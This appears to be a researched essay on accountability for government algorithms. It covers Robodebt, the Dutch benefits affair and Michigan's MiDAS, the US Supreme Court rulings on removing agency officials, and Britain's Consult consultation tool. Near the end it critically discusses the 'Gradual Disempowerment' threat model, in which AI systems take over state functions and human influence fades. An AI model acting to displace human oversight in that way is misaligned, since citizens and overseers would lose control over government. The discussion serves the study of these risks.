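Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. But in March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had told parliament that grades should be distributed much as in other years, and the model did roughly that. Blaming the software made Johnson look evasive, as the experiments on blame would predict. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned and the education department's most senior official lost his job, but Williamson stayed in post for another year.

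To defend the scheme, Australian ministers relied less on the software than on the Ombudsman. Whenever journalists, charities or opposition politicians objected, ministers cited his 2017 report as proof that the scheme was lawful. His independent office was supposed to check the department but ended up protecting it, partly because officials had given him misleading information. The royal commission later criticised Morrison, who had sent the proposal to the cabinet, for allowing his colleagues to be misled. He rejected the finding and said he had relied on officials' advice.

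The Dutch cabinet took responsibility collectively, so few individuals faced personal consequences for the affair. Most ministers stayed on as caretakers for almost a year, until a new government took office in January 2022. One serving minister left immediately, and Lodewijk Asscher, who had been social affairs minister in the previous government, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party.

Michigan's governor, Rick Snyder, replaced the leadership of the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency, and the victims' lawyers also sued companies that had helped to build the system. In December 2023, under a governor from the other party, the agency announced that it would replace its "antiquated Snyder-era technology system" (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues*, 2023). By then the software scandal had become a way to criticise a particular politician, as usually happens when an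 issue is repoliticized.

### Votes, turnout and trust

The Dutch election of March 2021 is the best test of whether voters punish such failures, because it came two months after the government resigned over one. The four governing parties rose from 76 to 78 of the 150 seats, and Mark Rutte, prime minister since 2010, formed another government with the same parties. His own party gained a seat. Leijten's Socialist Party, which had done much to expose the affair, fell from 14 seats to nine. Voters were probably thinking more about the pandemic than about the scandal.

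Omtzigt did much better than his party, winning over 340,000 personal votes. In 2023 his new party, which campaigned for better government, won 20 seats, but it lost all of them in 2025 after a troubled period in office. The affair gave him a following for a few years, then became less important to voters.

Dutch turnout fell from 81.9 per cent in 2017 to 78.7 per cent in 2021, but this is almost no evidence of how the victims responded. If all 43,000 parents recognised as victims had voted in 2017 and stayed at home in 2021, turnout would have fallen by only about a third of a percentage point. Turnout is a poor guide in Australia as well, because voting there is compulsory. The Australian government won the 2019 election although the mistaken debts had been public knowledge for more than two years. It lost in 2022, but many voters had other complaints about it. In England, the Conservatives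 did well in local elections nine months after the grading reversal, helped by a successful vaccination campaign.

In the Netherlands, the share of adults who trusted parliament fell from just over half in 2020 to about a quarter in 2022, according to Statistics Netherlands. The scandal may not explain all of this fall, because trust had been unusually high at the start of the pandemic, and 2022 also brought a bitter dispute over farming and a jump in energy prices. A better study of the scandal's effect would follow affected parents and similar parents who were not affected, and ask both groups whether officials would listen if they complained. The affected parents have much better reason than other people to say no, since many of them had complained for years.

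### Compensation and prosecutions in 2026

Australia settled a class action in 2020. The plaintiffs then appealed because the royal commission had uncovered new evidence. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, which would bring repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion.

Nobody has been prosecuted for designing or defending the scheme. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading another department while preparing the proposal for the cabinet and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared Morrison and three others of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because their key admissions could not be used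 in a criminal trial. The commission questioned witnesses in private, and Independent Australia's opinion piece *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* argues that the law would have allowed public hearings.

Dutch prosecutors decided in 2021 not to charge the tax authority. Every recognised parent has received at least €30,000, and the average is over €40,000. About 19,000 parents have applied for further damages, for example because they lost a home or a job, but only 3,300 had been paid by March 2026. The foundation that handles many of these claims settles about 300 a month but would need to settle 675 to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The minister in charge, Sandra Palmen, had warned her superiors at the tax authority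 in 2017 that they were acting unlawfully. In October 2026 the government sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines of the process, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026).

Compensation may not cover the harm. One mother received €197,092 and said it all went on debts, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. A court in The Hague has since ruled that the state must also compensate her three children, though it called the family's case exceptional.

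Michigan's victims got much less. The state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, 2024). About 40,000 people had been accused, but according to the AI Incident Database only about 8,100 were listed as eligible, because the settlement covered only people whose money the state had first seized on or after 9 March 2015. That averages about $2,470 per eligible person before legal fees.

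### Whether scandals correct the system

All four governments delegated decisions badly, but people found out, the decisions came back to courts and parliaments, and each government gave up the method that caused the scandal. This could be seen as democracy working. However, three of the four corrected themselves only after people had lost money, homes or years of their lives, and Australia's checks failed one after another before two claimants went to court.

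The optimistic reading is more convincing where victims can prove a mistake quickly. In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had emigrated, and it made parents prove that they still lived in the UK. The records were incomplete, and some families in Northern Ireland had flown home through Dublin. Thousands of parents could show that they had never moved abroad. After press reports that autumn, HMRC apologised, reviewed the cases and began checking employment records before stopping payments.

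Other errors are hard for the victim to prove or even notice. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail because of a high risk score cannot prove that she would have come back for her trial. A claimant whose benefit is £3 a week too low may never notice, or may not think it worth an appeal. England's students could point to their teachers' estimates, so the government awarded them those estimates as grades. This raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25 to 38 per cent, which put students whose teachers had been realistic at a disadvantage. Those students did not march, because they could not know that a more generous teacher would have got them a better grade.

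A government can also keep using the same software in another way after a scandal. During the pandemic, Michigan's agency still relied partly on rules in MiDAS to handle 2.1 million fraud investigations, according to an audit described by Michigan Capitol Confidential. In December 2022 about 800,000 were open, and in nearly 80 per cent of those the agency had paid nothing. Organised criminals were stealing unemployment benefits on a large scale at the time, so many of these claims were probably false, but people with genuine claims had to wait too.

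## Holding delegated bodies and algorithms to account

Two claimants had to take the Australian government to court to end Robodebt, although an ombudsman and a tribunal had already examined the scheme. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences. In the Robodebt case, the Ombudsman asked questions but got misleading answers. The tribunal reached the right judgment, but its rulings had no consequences beyond each claimant's case.

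### Mandates, hearings and overrides

Bovens counts as accountability only what happens after an actor has acted, so a narrow mandate doesn't qualify, but it does give the forum a standard to judge by. The governor of the Bank of England, for example, has to write an open letter to the chancellor if British inflation is more than a percentage point above or below its 2 per cent target. He explains why, what the Bank is doing about it and when he expects inflation to return to target. Mervyn King wrote the first letter in 2007. Andrew Bailey had to write a series of them after inflation rose to 11.1 per cent in October 2022, and nobody on the rate-setting committee lost their job.

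In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out conditions for delegation. He thinks a legislature should give a task to an independent body only if it can state a goal clear enough to monitor, society's preferences about that goal are fairly settled, and politicians would have trouble sticking to it themselves. The body should also have tools that are known to work, and it should not have to make major choices about who gains and who loses. This last condition is the hardest to apply, since every interest rate rise moves money from borrowers to savers. It makes sense as a ban on a central bank picking winners, but not as a ban on every policy that has them. Buying some companies' bonds and not others' comes much closer to picking winners than setting an interest rate does.

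Tucker also wants the body to publish how it intends to use its discretion, so that people can tell whether it has been consistent. The Bank of England publishes the minutes of each rate decision and every member's vote, so a member of parliament can ask a named economist why she voted for a cut. The ECB publishes an account of its discussions but not how each member voted. Its defenders argue that national governors would otherwise come under pressure at home to vote for their own country's interests. This is a reasonable fear, but keeping the votes secret makes individual members harder to question.

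The ECB's president usually appears before the European Parliament's economic committee four times a year. Each member gets a few minutes for a question and its answer, which leaves little time to follow up an evasive reply. The Parliament can criticise the bank in a resolution, but it cannot dismiss the president or change the mandate, and the EU treaties forbid it to give the bank instructions. This arrangement has three of Bovens's four elements of accountability, but the fourth, consequences, is almost missing unless embarrassment counts as one.

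Parliamentary hearings sometimes hold central bank officials to account. In 2017 the House of Commons Treasury Committee found that Charlotte Hogg, whom the government had chosen as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, had failed to declare that her brother held a senior job at Barclays, a bank she would have helped to regulate. The committee had no power to block her appointment, but she resigned after it published its criticism. However, it is easier to shame officials for breaking a rule than for making a bad forecast, so hearings probably affect their conduct more than their policy decisions.

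Courts have had a similarly limited effect on monetary policy. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the ECB had not shown it had properly weighed the side effects of its bond purchases. The ECB responded with a fuller explanation, releasing documents to the German government and parliament. Both declared themselves satisfied, and the purchases continued.

An emergency override lets elected politicians overrule an independent body. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury can direct the Bank on interest rates in "extreme economic circumstances". It must put the order before parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it. No government has used this power. Using it would oblige the minister to defend the decision in public, unlike private pressure on the governor. The European Central Bank's statute contains no similar power.

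### Two American rulings on one day

For most of the past century, American presidents could dismiss the heads of many agencies only for reasons set out in law. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In March 2025 Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of wrongdoing. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued.

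On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* against Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) member whom President Trump had fired. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to fire at will anyone who exercises it for him. He relied on James Madison's 1789 argument that officials of every rank should depend on the president, and the president on the community. The FTC writes binding rules, prosecutes companies and judges cases under about 80 laws, which Roberts regarded as plainly executive work. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, in which it had treated the FTC's work differently.

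Slaughter had proposed letting Congress protect officials from dismissal where this was reasonable. Roberts replied that this would let Congress take the Environmental Protection Agency, or most of the Justice Department, out of the president's control. He left open whether the rule applied to the Federal Reserve. Members of at least eight independent agencies had gone to court over their removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, so the ruling affects far more than competition law. Some of these agencies protect people from workplace discrimination and unsafe toys, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

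The second case concerned Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve whose term runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, head of the federal housing finance agency, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the central bank, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better loans. Less than half an hour later, Trump called on her to resign. On 25 August he announced that he was firing her for cause, which no president had done to a Federal Reserve governor. Cook denies the allegation. A district judge ordered that she stay in office while she challenged the dismissal, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

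In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court refused by five votes to four. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The law allows a president to remove a governor "for cause" but does not define the phrase. The government argued that courts could not review the president's view of what counted as cause and that, even if they could, cause included any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. Roberts answered that either argument would in effect let presidents fire governors at will.

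He also rejected Cook's argument that only failings in office, or ineligibility for it, could count as cause. Accepting it would probably have ended the case, because the alleged fraud came before her appointment. Instead he set a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Courts should ask whether the stated cause shows that she is unfit for the post or whether the president simply wants someone more congenial.

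The Court decided the application on the narrower ground that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and had received none of them. The justices did not decide whether the allegation was true or would be serious enough to justify firing her. According to AP, Roberts wrote in a footnote that nothing prevented Trump from "trying again" with a proper procedure.

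### Removal as democratic control, and the case against it

Roberts's argument in *Slaughter* is about accountability. Voters who dislike what the FTC does cannot vote against its commissioners, but they can vote against a president who controls them. When presidents could not fire commissioners, they could deny responsibility for unpopular decisions. On this view, independence mainly helps politicians avoid blame. In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, Caruso (2026), writing for a legal group that campaigned for this outcome, objects that the same officials could set policy, bring cases and decide them with "no meaningful check on their power". Clarence Thomas applied the argument to the Federal Reserve. In his *Cook* dissent, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026), he criticised the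 majority for defending a bank that uses executive power "free from accountability".

Opponents of the *Slaughter* ruling worry about how officials will decide cases when the president can dismiss them at any time. Congress gave many of their agencies several members from both parties so that they would base decisions on expertise and evidence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, called the majority's reasoning a "half-baked theory of executive power" and predicted chaos, according to the ABA Journal. If an agency is investigating a company owned by a friend of the president, a commissioner who wants to keep her job has a reason to close the investigation, even if the president never asks her to.

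Roberts accepts this reasoning for interest rates. He wrote in *Cook* that a governor who could lose her job over any alleged misstep would think of that when deciding "what to say and how to vote". The same is surely true of a commissioner judging a fraud case. Roberts treats the two differently on historical grounds. The country's early national banks were independent of the president, and Alexander Hamilton warned in 1790 that even a suspicion of political control would damage a bank's credit. This may be good constitutional law, but it does not show that impartiality matters less in an agency that investigates toy makers. The distinction is also awkward because the Federal Reserve supervises banks and writes binding rules, which looks much like the work Roberts called executive at the FTC.

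The link from officials to voters is weaker in practice than in Madison's account. Americans vote for president once every four years, and that one vote has to cover wars, taxes and every agency. A second-term president cannot run again, though voters can still punish his party for what he does. Dismissal at will also leaves out most of what Bovens means by accountability. Slaughter lost her job without anyone asking her to explain a decision or finding fault with one.

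Dismissal for cause has the opposite weakness. It requires explanation and judgment, but it covers misconduct, not honest mistakes. A governor whose votes help cause a needless recession cannot be dismissed for them before her term ends. Voters probably care more about the recession than about her mortgage, but for accountability over the recession they have to rely on hearings and on Congress changing the mandate.

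Protecting only one agency's independence may also not preserve it for long, because independence is easier to defend when it applies to every regulator. Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, told AP that the Federal Reserve's independence is "not as robust" now that it is the only independent agency left in Washington.

### What happened to Cook after the ruling

Trump tried again in a memorandum dated 7 October 2026, which set up a committee to investigate whether there was cause to remove Cook. Its members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead another agency; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labour secretary. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports that he planned a closed four-hour hearing for 5 November, two days after the congressional elections.

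Cook's lawyers at first said that she welcomed the chance to clear her name, but on 17 November they announced that she would not attend the hearing. Her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision Trump had already made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration had by then moved the hearing to 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*. It has warned her that the committee may draw adverse inferences if she stays away.

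On paper, the hearing provides what was missing in 2025, since Cook would hear the evidence and answer it before any decision. But the people hearing her case owe their positions to the president, who has already tried to fire her. The government can fairly reply that the law gives the decision to the president, so somebody working for him has to advise him, and that a court can review the result. Much therefore depends on how closely judges examine the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice did so closely in 2019, when it annulled Latvia's decision to bar its central bank governor from office over bribery allegations because the Latvian government had not given the court enough evidence of misconduct.

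The campaign against Cook has not produced the lower interest rates Trump wants. The Federal Reserve raised rates in September 2026 under Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had chosen as chairman, and Cook has always voted with the majority. A threat to a governor's job may still affect votes in ways nobody outside the committee can see.

### What the mechanisms become for software

Software does not fear dismissal and cannot be embarrassed in a hearing, so any consequences have to fall on the people who chose it, built it or run it. Each mechanism has a rough equivalent:

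| Mechanism | Independent central bank | Algorithm or AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | An inflation target | A stated purpose and limits on use |
| Appointment and removal | Fixed terms, dismissal for cause | Purchase, and the power to switch it off |
| Hearings | The governor answers a committee | A named official answers, and auditors test the system |
| Published reasons | Minutes and votes | Register entries, and explanations to individuals |
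| Judicial review | A court checks that the bank kept to the law | An appeal against one decision, or a case against the whole system |
| Emergency override | A direction from the Treasury | Suspension, with officials taking over |

The first and last rows matter more for software than they may seem to. A score designed to help social workers offer a family support can later be used to help officials decide whose children to take away, without any new law. Suspending the software does little good if no officials remain who can do the work.

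*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that American agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo distinguishes between understanding why a government made a decision and knowing who is responsible for it. *Slaughter* helps only with knowing who is responsible. If an agency's software wrongly refuses 5,000 claims, people now know that the president could have fired the agency's head, but this doesn't help anyone find the fault.

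Caputo's remedy has three parts. An agency would keep a file on each system, recording its purpose, test results and versions. It would have to consult the public again whenever a change to a model in effect changed the rule. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard, instead of deferring to their expertise. The second part addresses a gap. If an agency replaces one language model with a newer one, some claimants who would have qualified under the old model may be refused, although parliament and ministers have changed nothing. The third part depends on who writes the standard, and judges who cannot tell a good economic forecast from a bad one may be no better at judging audits.

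Courts can stop a whole algorithmic system if the government will not explain it. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, which combined data from many public bodies to identify people at higher risk of benefit fraud. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, so the court could not check how it worked. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government did not appeal. Central banks seldom face such consequences for failing to explain their decisions.

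### Whether registers are complete

A register lets the public see which algorithms an authority uses. Britain's central government departments have had to publish records of certain tools since 2024. In May 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published one such record, *Consult*, on a tool then at an early stage that sorts the public's replies to government consultations into themes. The record lists the senior official responsible, the language model (GPT-4o) and the results of a test that compared the tool with two policy advisers, using a more senior colleague's answers as the standard.

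The model agreed with the senior colleague on whether a reply supported the proposal about 85 per cent of the time, a rate similar to the advisers'. It agreed on themes 62 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 73 per cent for the advisers. The model took three minutes to do work that took people six hours. Most citizens could find out much less about how officials read their letters.

On appeals, the department wrote that the tool makes no decisions, "so no appeals process exists". That is correct in law, but a theme that the software misses may never reach the minister. If the tool agreed with the senior colleague 85 per cent of the time, it would class about 150 of 1,000 consultation replies differently. Officials can correct the labels if they read enough of the replies to notice the mistakes.

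Registers have been far from complete. In a survey published by Britain's National Audit Office in March 2024, 32 of 87 public bodies said they were using AI. By January 2025 the government had published only 33 records, according to the Commons Public Accounts Committee, and some described tools that did not use AI. The government has published more since. The Dutch register, which opened in December 2022, is larger. But in October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that central government bodies were using or trying out, and found only 5 per cent in the register. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433 systems.

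Some gaps in the register are legitimate, since police forces have reasons to hide how they detect fraud, and many of the unregistered systems were experiments or office tools. But the authority decides what to register and writes the entry, so the systems most likely to cause trouble may be the least likely to appear. Auditors can correct this because, unlike a journalist browsing the register, they can demand a full list.

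### Impact assessments and the right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. High-risk uses include deciding who gets welfare benefits. The assessment has to state who will be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and what happens if things go wrong. People seriously affected by a decision made using such a system can also demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

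These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so claimants will probably have to wait for it too. The Act as adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

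An impact assessment is done before the decision, so, like a mandate, it sets a standard for later judgment. It is weakened because the authority assesses its own plan, usually after deciding that it wants the system. The assessment would be more effective if an outside body could reject it.

Europeans already have some rights before 2027. Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted decisions made entirely by machines, and where it allows them, people can usually ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so an organisation can't escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score recommends. In 2025 the court added that people can ask for an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

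### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Most of these laws rely on a person to correct the algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. Reviewers tend to accept wrong recommendations and overrule right ones, and their presence makes a faulty system look safe. It also lets the agency and the supplier blame someone junior. Green would require agencies to prove in advance that a system is suitable and that their reviewers improve its decisions, then submit that evidence to democratic review.

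Later research supports him in part. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. When overruling it, 90 per cent of the judges predicted misconduct before trial less accurately than the algorithm did, while the other 10 per cent predicted it more accurately. A rule that simply requires a human decision does not distinguish between these two groups.

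Michigan's unemployment agency offers a cruder comparison. When the state reviewed the agency's fraud findings, 93 per cent of those made by software alone were wrong, as were about 44 per cent of those in which an employee had taken some part. Human involvement may have halved the error rate, or employees may have handled clearer cases. Either way, with nearly half of those findings wrong, employees' involvement did not bring the system under control.

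There is also evidence against the view that people defer too readily to algorithms. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child protection hotline saw a risk score for each family, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. In a series of Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no sign that people followed advice from an algorithm more readily than the same advice from a human expert. Their last experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits affair, which may have made them unusually wary.

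The hotline staff had information that the software lacked, because they had spoken to the caller. A reviewer who sees only the data behind the score has little basis for disagreeing with it. Reviewers also need time, and an official who has to approve 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Agencies could find out whether review works by slipping cases with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using fake images of weapons.

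Appeals let claimants give a reviewer new information, such as a payslip or a doctor's letter. They also show how often first decisions are wrong. In recent years, British tribunals have overturned well over half of the disability benefit decisions they heard, which were made by human officials. But most people who are refused never reach a tribunal, and those with the poorest health or the least education may be the most likely to give up.

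One successful appeal against a software decision can reveal an error that affects thousands of other people, because the system applied the same calculation to all of them. Australia's department corrected only the cases it lost. A legislature could prevent this by requiring an agency to publish the ruling and recheck everyone whose case was calculated the same way. This would be expensive, and an agency might settle strong appeals early to avoid a ruling.

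## Whether participation can continue without influence when AI systems do much of the governing

An appeal can correct a wrong decision about one claimant, but it does little for people who object to the rule itself. They have to vote, lobby or respond to a consultation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people may keep doing these things with less and less effect as AI systems take over the state's work. The paper applies the same reasoning to the economy and culture, and argues that the process could end in human extinction. It reasons from incentives and history and presents no measurements.

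### The argument about the state

Applied to government, the argument has five steps:

1. AI systems take over much of the state's work, including administration, policing and the drafting of laws.
2. The state then depends less on its citizens for taxes, labour and cooperation.
3. Officials cannot properly check the work they receive.
4. Elections and consultations go on.
5. What citizens say through them changes decisions less and less.

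Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because rival states will, because software is cheaper than officials, and because it does not refuse orders or form factions. Parliaments can legislate against this, as the EU has done by restricting fully automated decisions. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries with such limits may fall behind those without them, so the limits will mostly delay automation. This argument is strong for armies but weak for benefits offices. Taking six weeks instead of one to process disability claims does not expose a country to invasion, and a parliament that wants human caseworkers can pay for them.

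The claim about dependence comes from the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive because they needed people's taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues compare a highly automated state to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. If AI companies produced most of a country's output, taxes on their profits could replace taxes on wages, and the government would lose a reason to keep people educated and content.

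The analogy is weak as a prediction for established democracies. Norway pays for around a fifth of its public spending from oil money and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy before it found oil. Many oil-rich autocracies were already autocracies before they produced oil. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over time and reported in 2011 that they found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic, though Michael Ross has argued that it has helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s. British pensioners don't fit the theory well either. Most of them no longer work or pay much income tax, yet politicians have protected the triple lock on state pensions for years because pensioners vote.

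The comparison with oil understates the danger in one respect, however. A ruler with oil money still has to hire police officers and tax inspectors, who can refuse an order or leak a document. AI systems could do some of that work. The pensioners' votes count partly because people are willing to run elections and carry out the results.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI systems' decisions to become too complex for people to review without the help of more AI. But ministers already rely on engineers and epidemiologists whose work they cannot follow, and auditors can test a system's results without understanding how it reached them. The harder problem is keeping enough staff who can tell whether a result is good. Sahoo's short workshop paper, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026), argues that this ability decays with disuse until nobody can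 challenge the software. Sahoo estimates that this would take 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as registers for contesting decisions. These figures come from a simulation of assumed relationships, not from observing any government, so they illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it.

Few people dispute that elections will continue. One objection to the idea that they would lose their influence is that a free election can still change a great deal, including how much a government delegates. In March 2025 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published plans to cut disability benefits. It consulted the public on some of them, but not on the most contested one, a stricter test for the personal independence payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of disability. More than 120 Labour members of parliament signed an amendment to block the bill. On 1 July,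 the day after the consultation closed, ministers dropped the stricter test. Members of parliament, who have to face their constituents, had changed a decision that the consultation did not cover. They were able to because they had their own sources of information, which they might not have if they and the ministers relied on the same AI advice.

The last step matters most, and one hopeful objection to it is that AI could widen participation by helping people who find it hard to write, translating their replies, or interviewing thousands of people at once. DSIT hopes that cheaper analysis will let the government run more consultations. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend faster democratic processes and AI delegates that argue on people's behalf. These changes would give people more voice, but a government could receive ten times as many replies without any of them changing its decision.

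### How Consult sorts replies

Consult, the British government's tool for sorting the public's replies to consultations, is a small, early example of AI processing what citizens tell ministers. A language model reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes. Officials edit the list, the model labels each answer with the themes it finds, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

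In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales for the government, used the AI tool Consult on its call for evidence. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. In an earlier trial in Scotland, a typical check took 23 seconds. At that speed, the experts could have checked only about 3,400 responses in 22 hours, so most responses probably reached the Commission only as labels.

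Organisations got more attention than individuals. The Independent Water Commission (2025) reports that policy experts read each of the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities. About 48,300 of its 50,114 responses came through campaigns by groups such as 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. People who clicked through a campaign survey may not have expected anyone to read their answers closely, but the software also sorted replies from people who answered the questionnaire in their own words.

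The government usually reports Consult's accuracy as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the tool's labels match a person's. Suppose that a reviewer finds themes A and C in an answer, and the tool finds only A. Everything the tool found was right, so its precision is 1. It found one of the two themes, so its recall is 0.5. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

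Evaluators calculate this score for each answer and take the average. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 0.76 for the Scottish trial, on a consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. In an earlier test, two people labelling the same answers scored 0.81 against each other, so the tool agreed with a human reviewer only slightly less than another human would have.

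For the water review, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of experts, who scored 0.74 against each other. The government also announced that Consult agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. This comparison overstates the tool's advantage, because it is easier to match either of two groups than to match a particular one. If agreement means identical labels, Consult matched both groups on at most 55 per cent of answers and only one group on the rest of the 83 per cent. Its average agreement with each group was therefore at most (83 + 55) / 2, or 69 per cent, which is still higher than the 55 per cent between the groups.

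Some other results probably overstate how well people and the software agree, because reviewers saw the software's answer before giving their own. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tested a similar tool. The tool scored 0.75 against labels from people who had not seen its answers, and 0.93 when reviewers corrected its answers instead. The two tests used different questions, but a gap that large suggests that reviewers accepted many doubtful labels.

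The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), written by the government team that built the tool, has a similar weakness. It reports that Consult scored 0.816 against a reviewer on the DWP's consultation, while two reviewers scored only 0.710 against each other. But the reviewers always started from Consult's labels, and policy staff had revised the list of themes between the two measurements. Consult did much worse in the first round on answers from an outside campaign, which asked people how losing PIP would affect their lives. It scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers, who scored only 0.48 against each other. After revisions, the score rose to 0.86.

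### How a rare view can disappear

Makinson and colleagues care more about the order of the themes than the exact number of answers under each, because they regard the order as the main influence on policy recommendations. Most themes barely moved in the ranking when reviewers corrected the tool's labels. But the analysis can omit a view entirely without changing the ranking or noticeably lowering the F1 score.

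Suppose 1,000 people answer a question and each raises one theme. Ten of them warn that a cosmetic treatment is dangerous for people with a rare blood disorder. The tool labels the other 990 answers perfectly and misses all ten warnings. Its average F1 score is (990 × 1 + 10 × 0) / 1,000, or 0.99. The warning is the least common theme whether it is counted ten times or not at all, so the ranking of themes does not change. The tool would get an almost perfect result in an evaluation, and the minister would never learn about the blood disorder.

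The Scottish trial contains a milder version of this. On one question, reviewers found the rarest theme in ten answers. Consult found it in five of those and wrongly in one other. The theme still ranked last, but the two most common themes changed places because Consult assigned the one it ranked first to 84 answers where reviewers thought it did not belong.

A view can also be missing from the list of themes. Reviewers in Scotland used the label "Other" 793 times, for answers that fitted no listed theme or were hard to classify, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Reviewers later thought that most of the missing themes had been on the longer list Consult first produced, and were lost when that list was shortened.

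In the DWP trial, Consult could not mark an answer as raising a theme missing from the list. Reviewers could, and did so for 4.5 per cent of the 70,738 answers they checked in the main round, or about 3,200. The Incubator for AI interprets this low percentage as a sign that the list was complete enough. It also left themes found in fewer than 5 per cent of answers out of its test of the rankings, which would exclude a concern raised by 240 people in 5,000.

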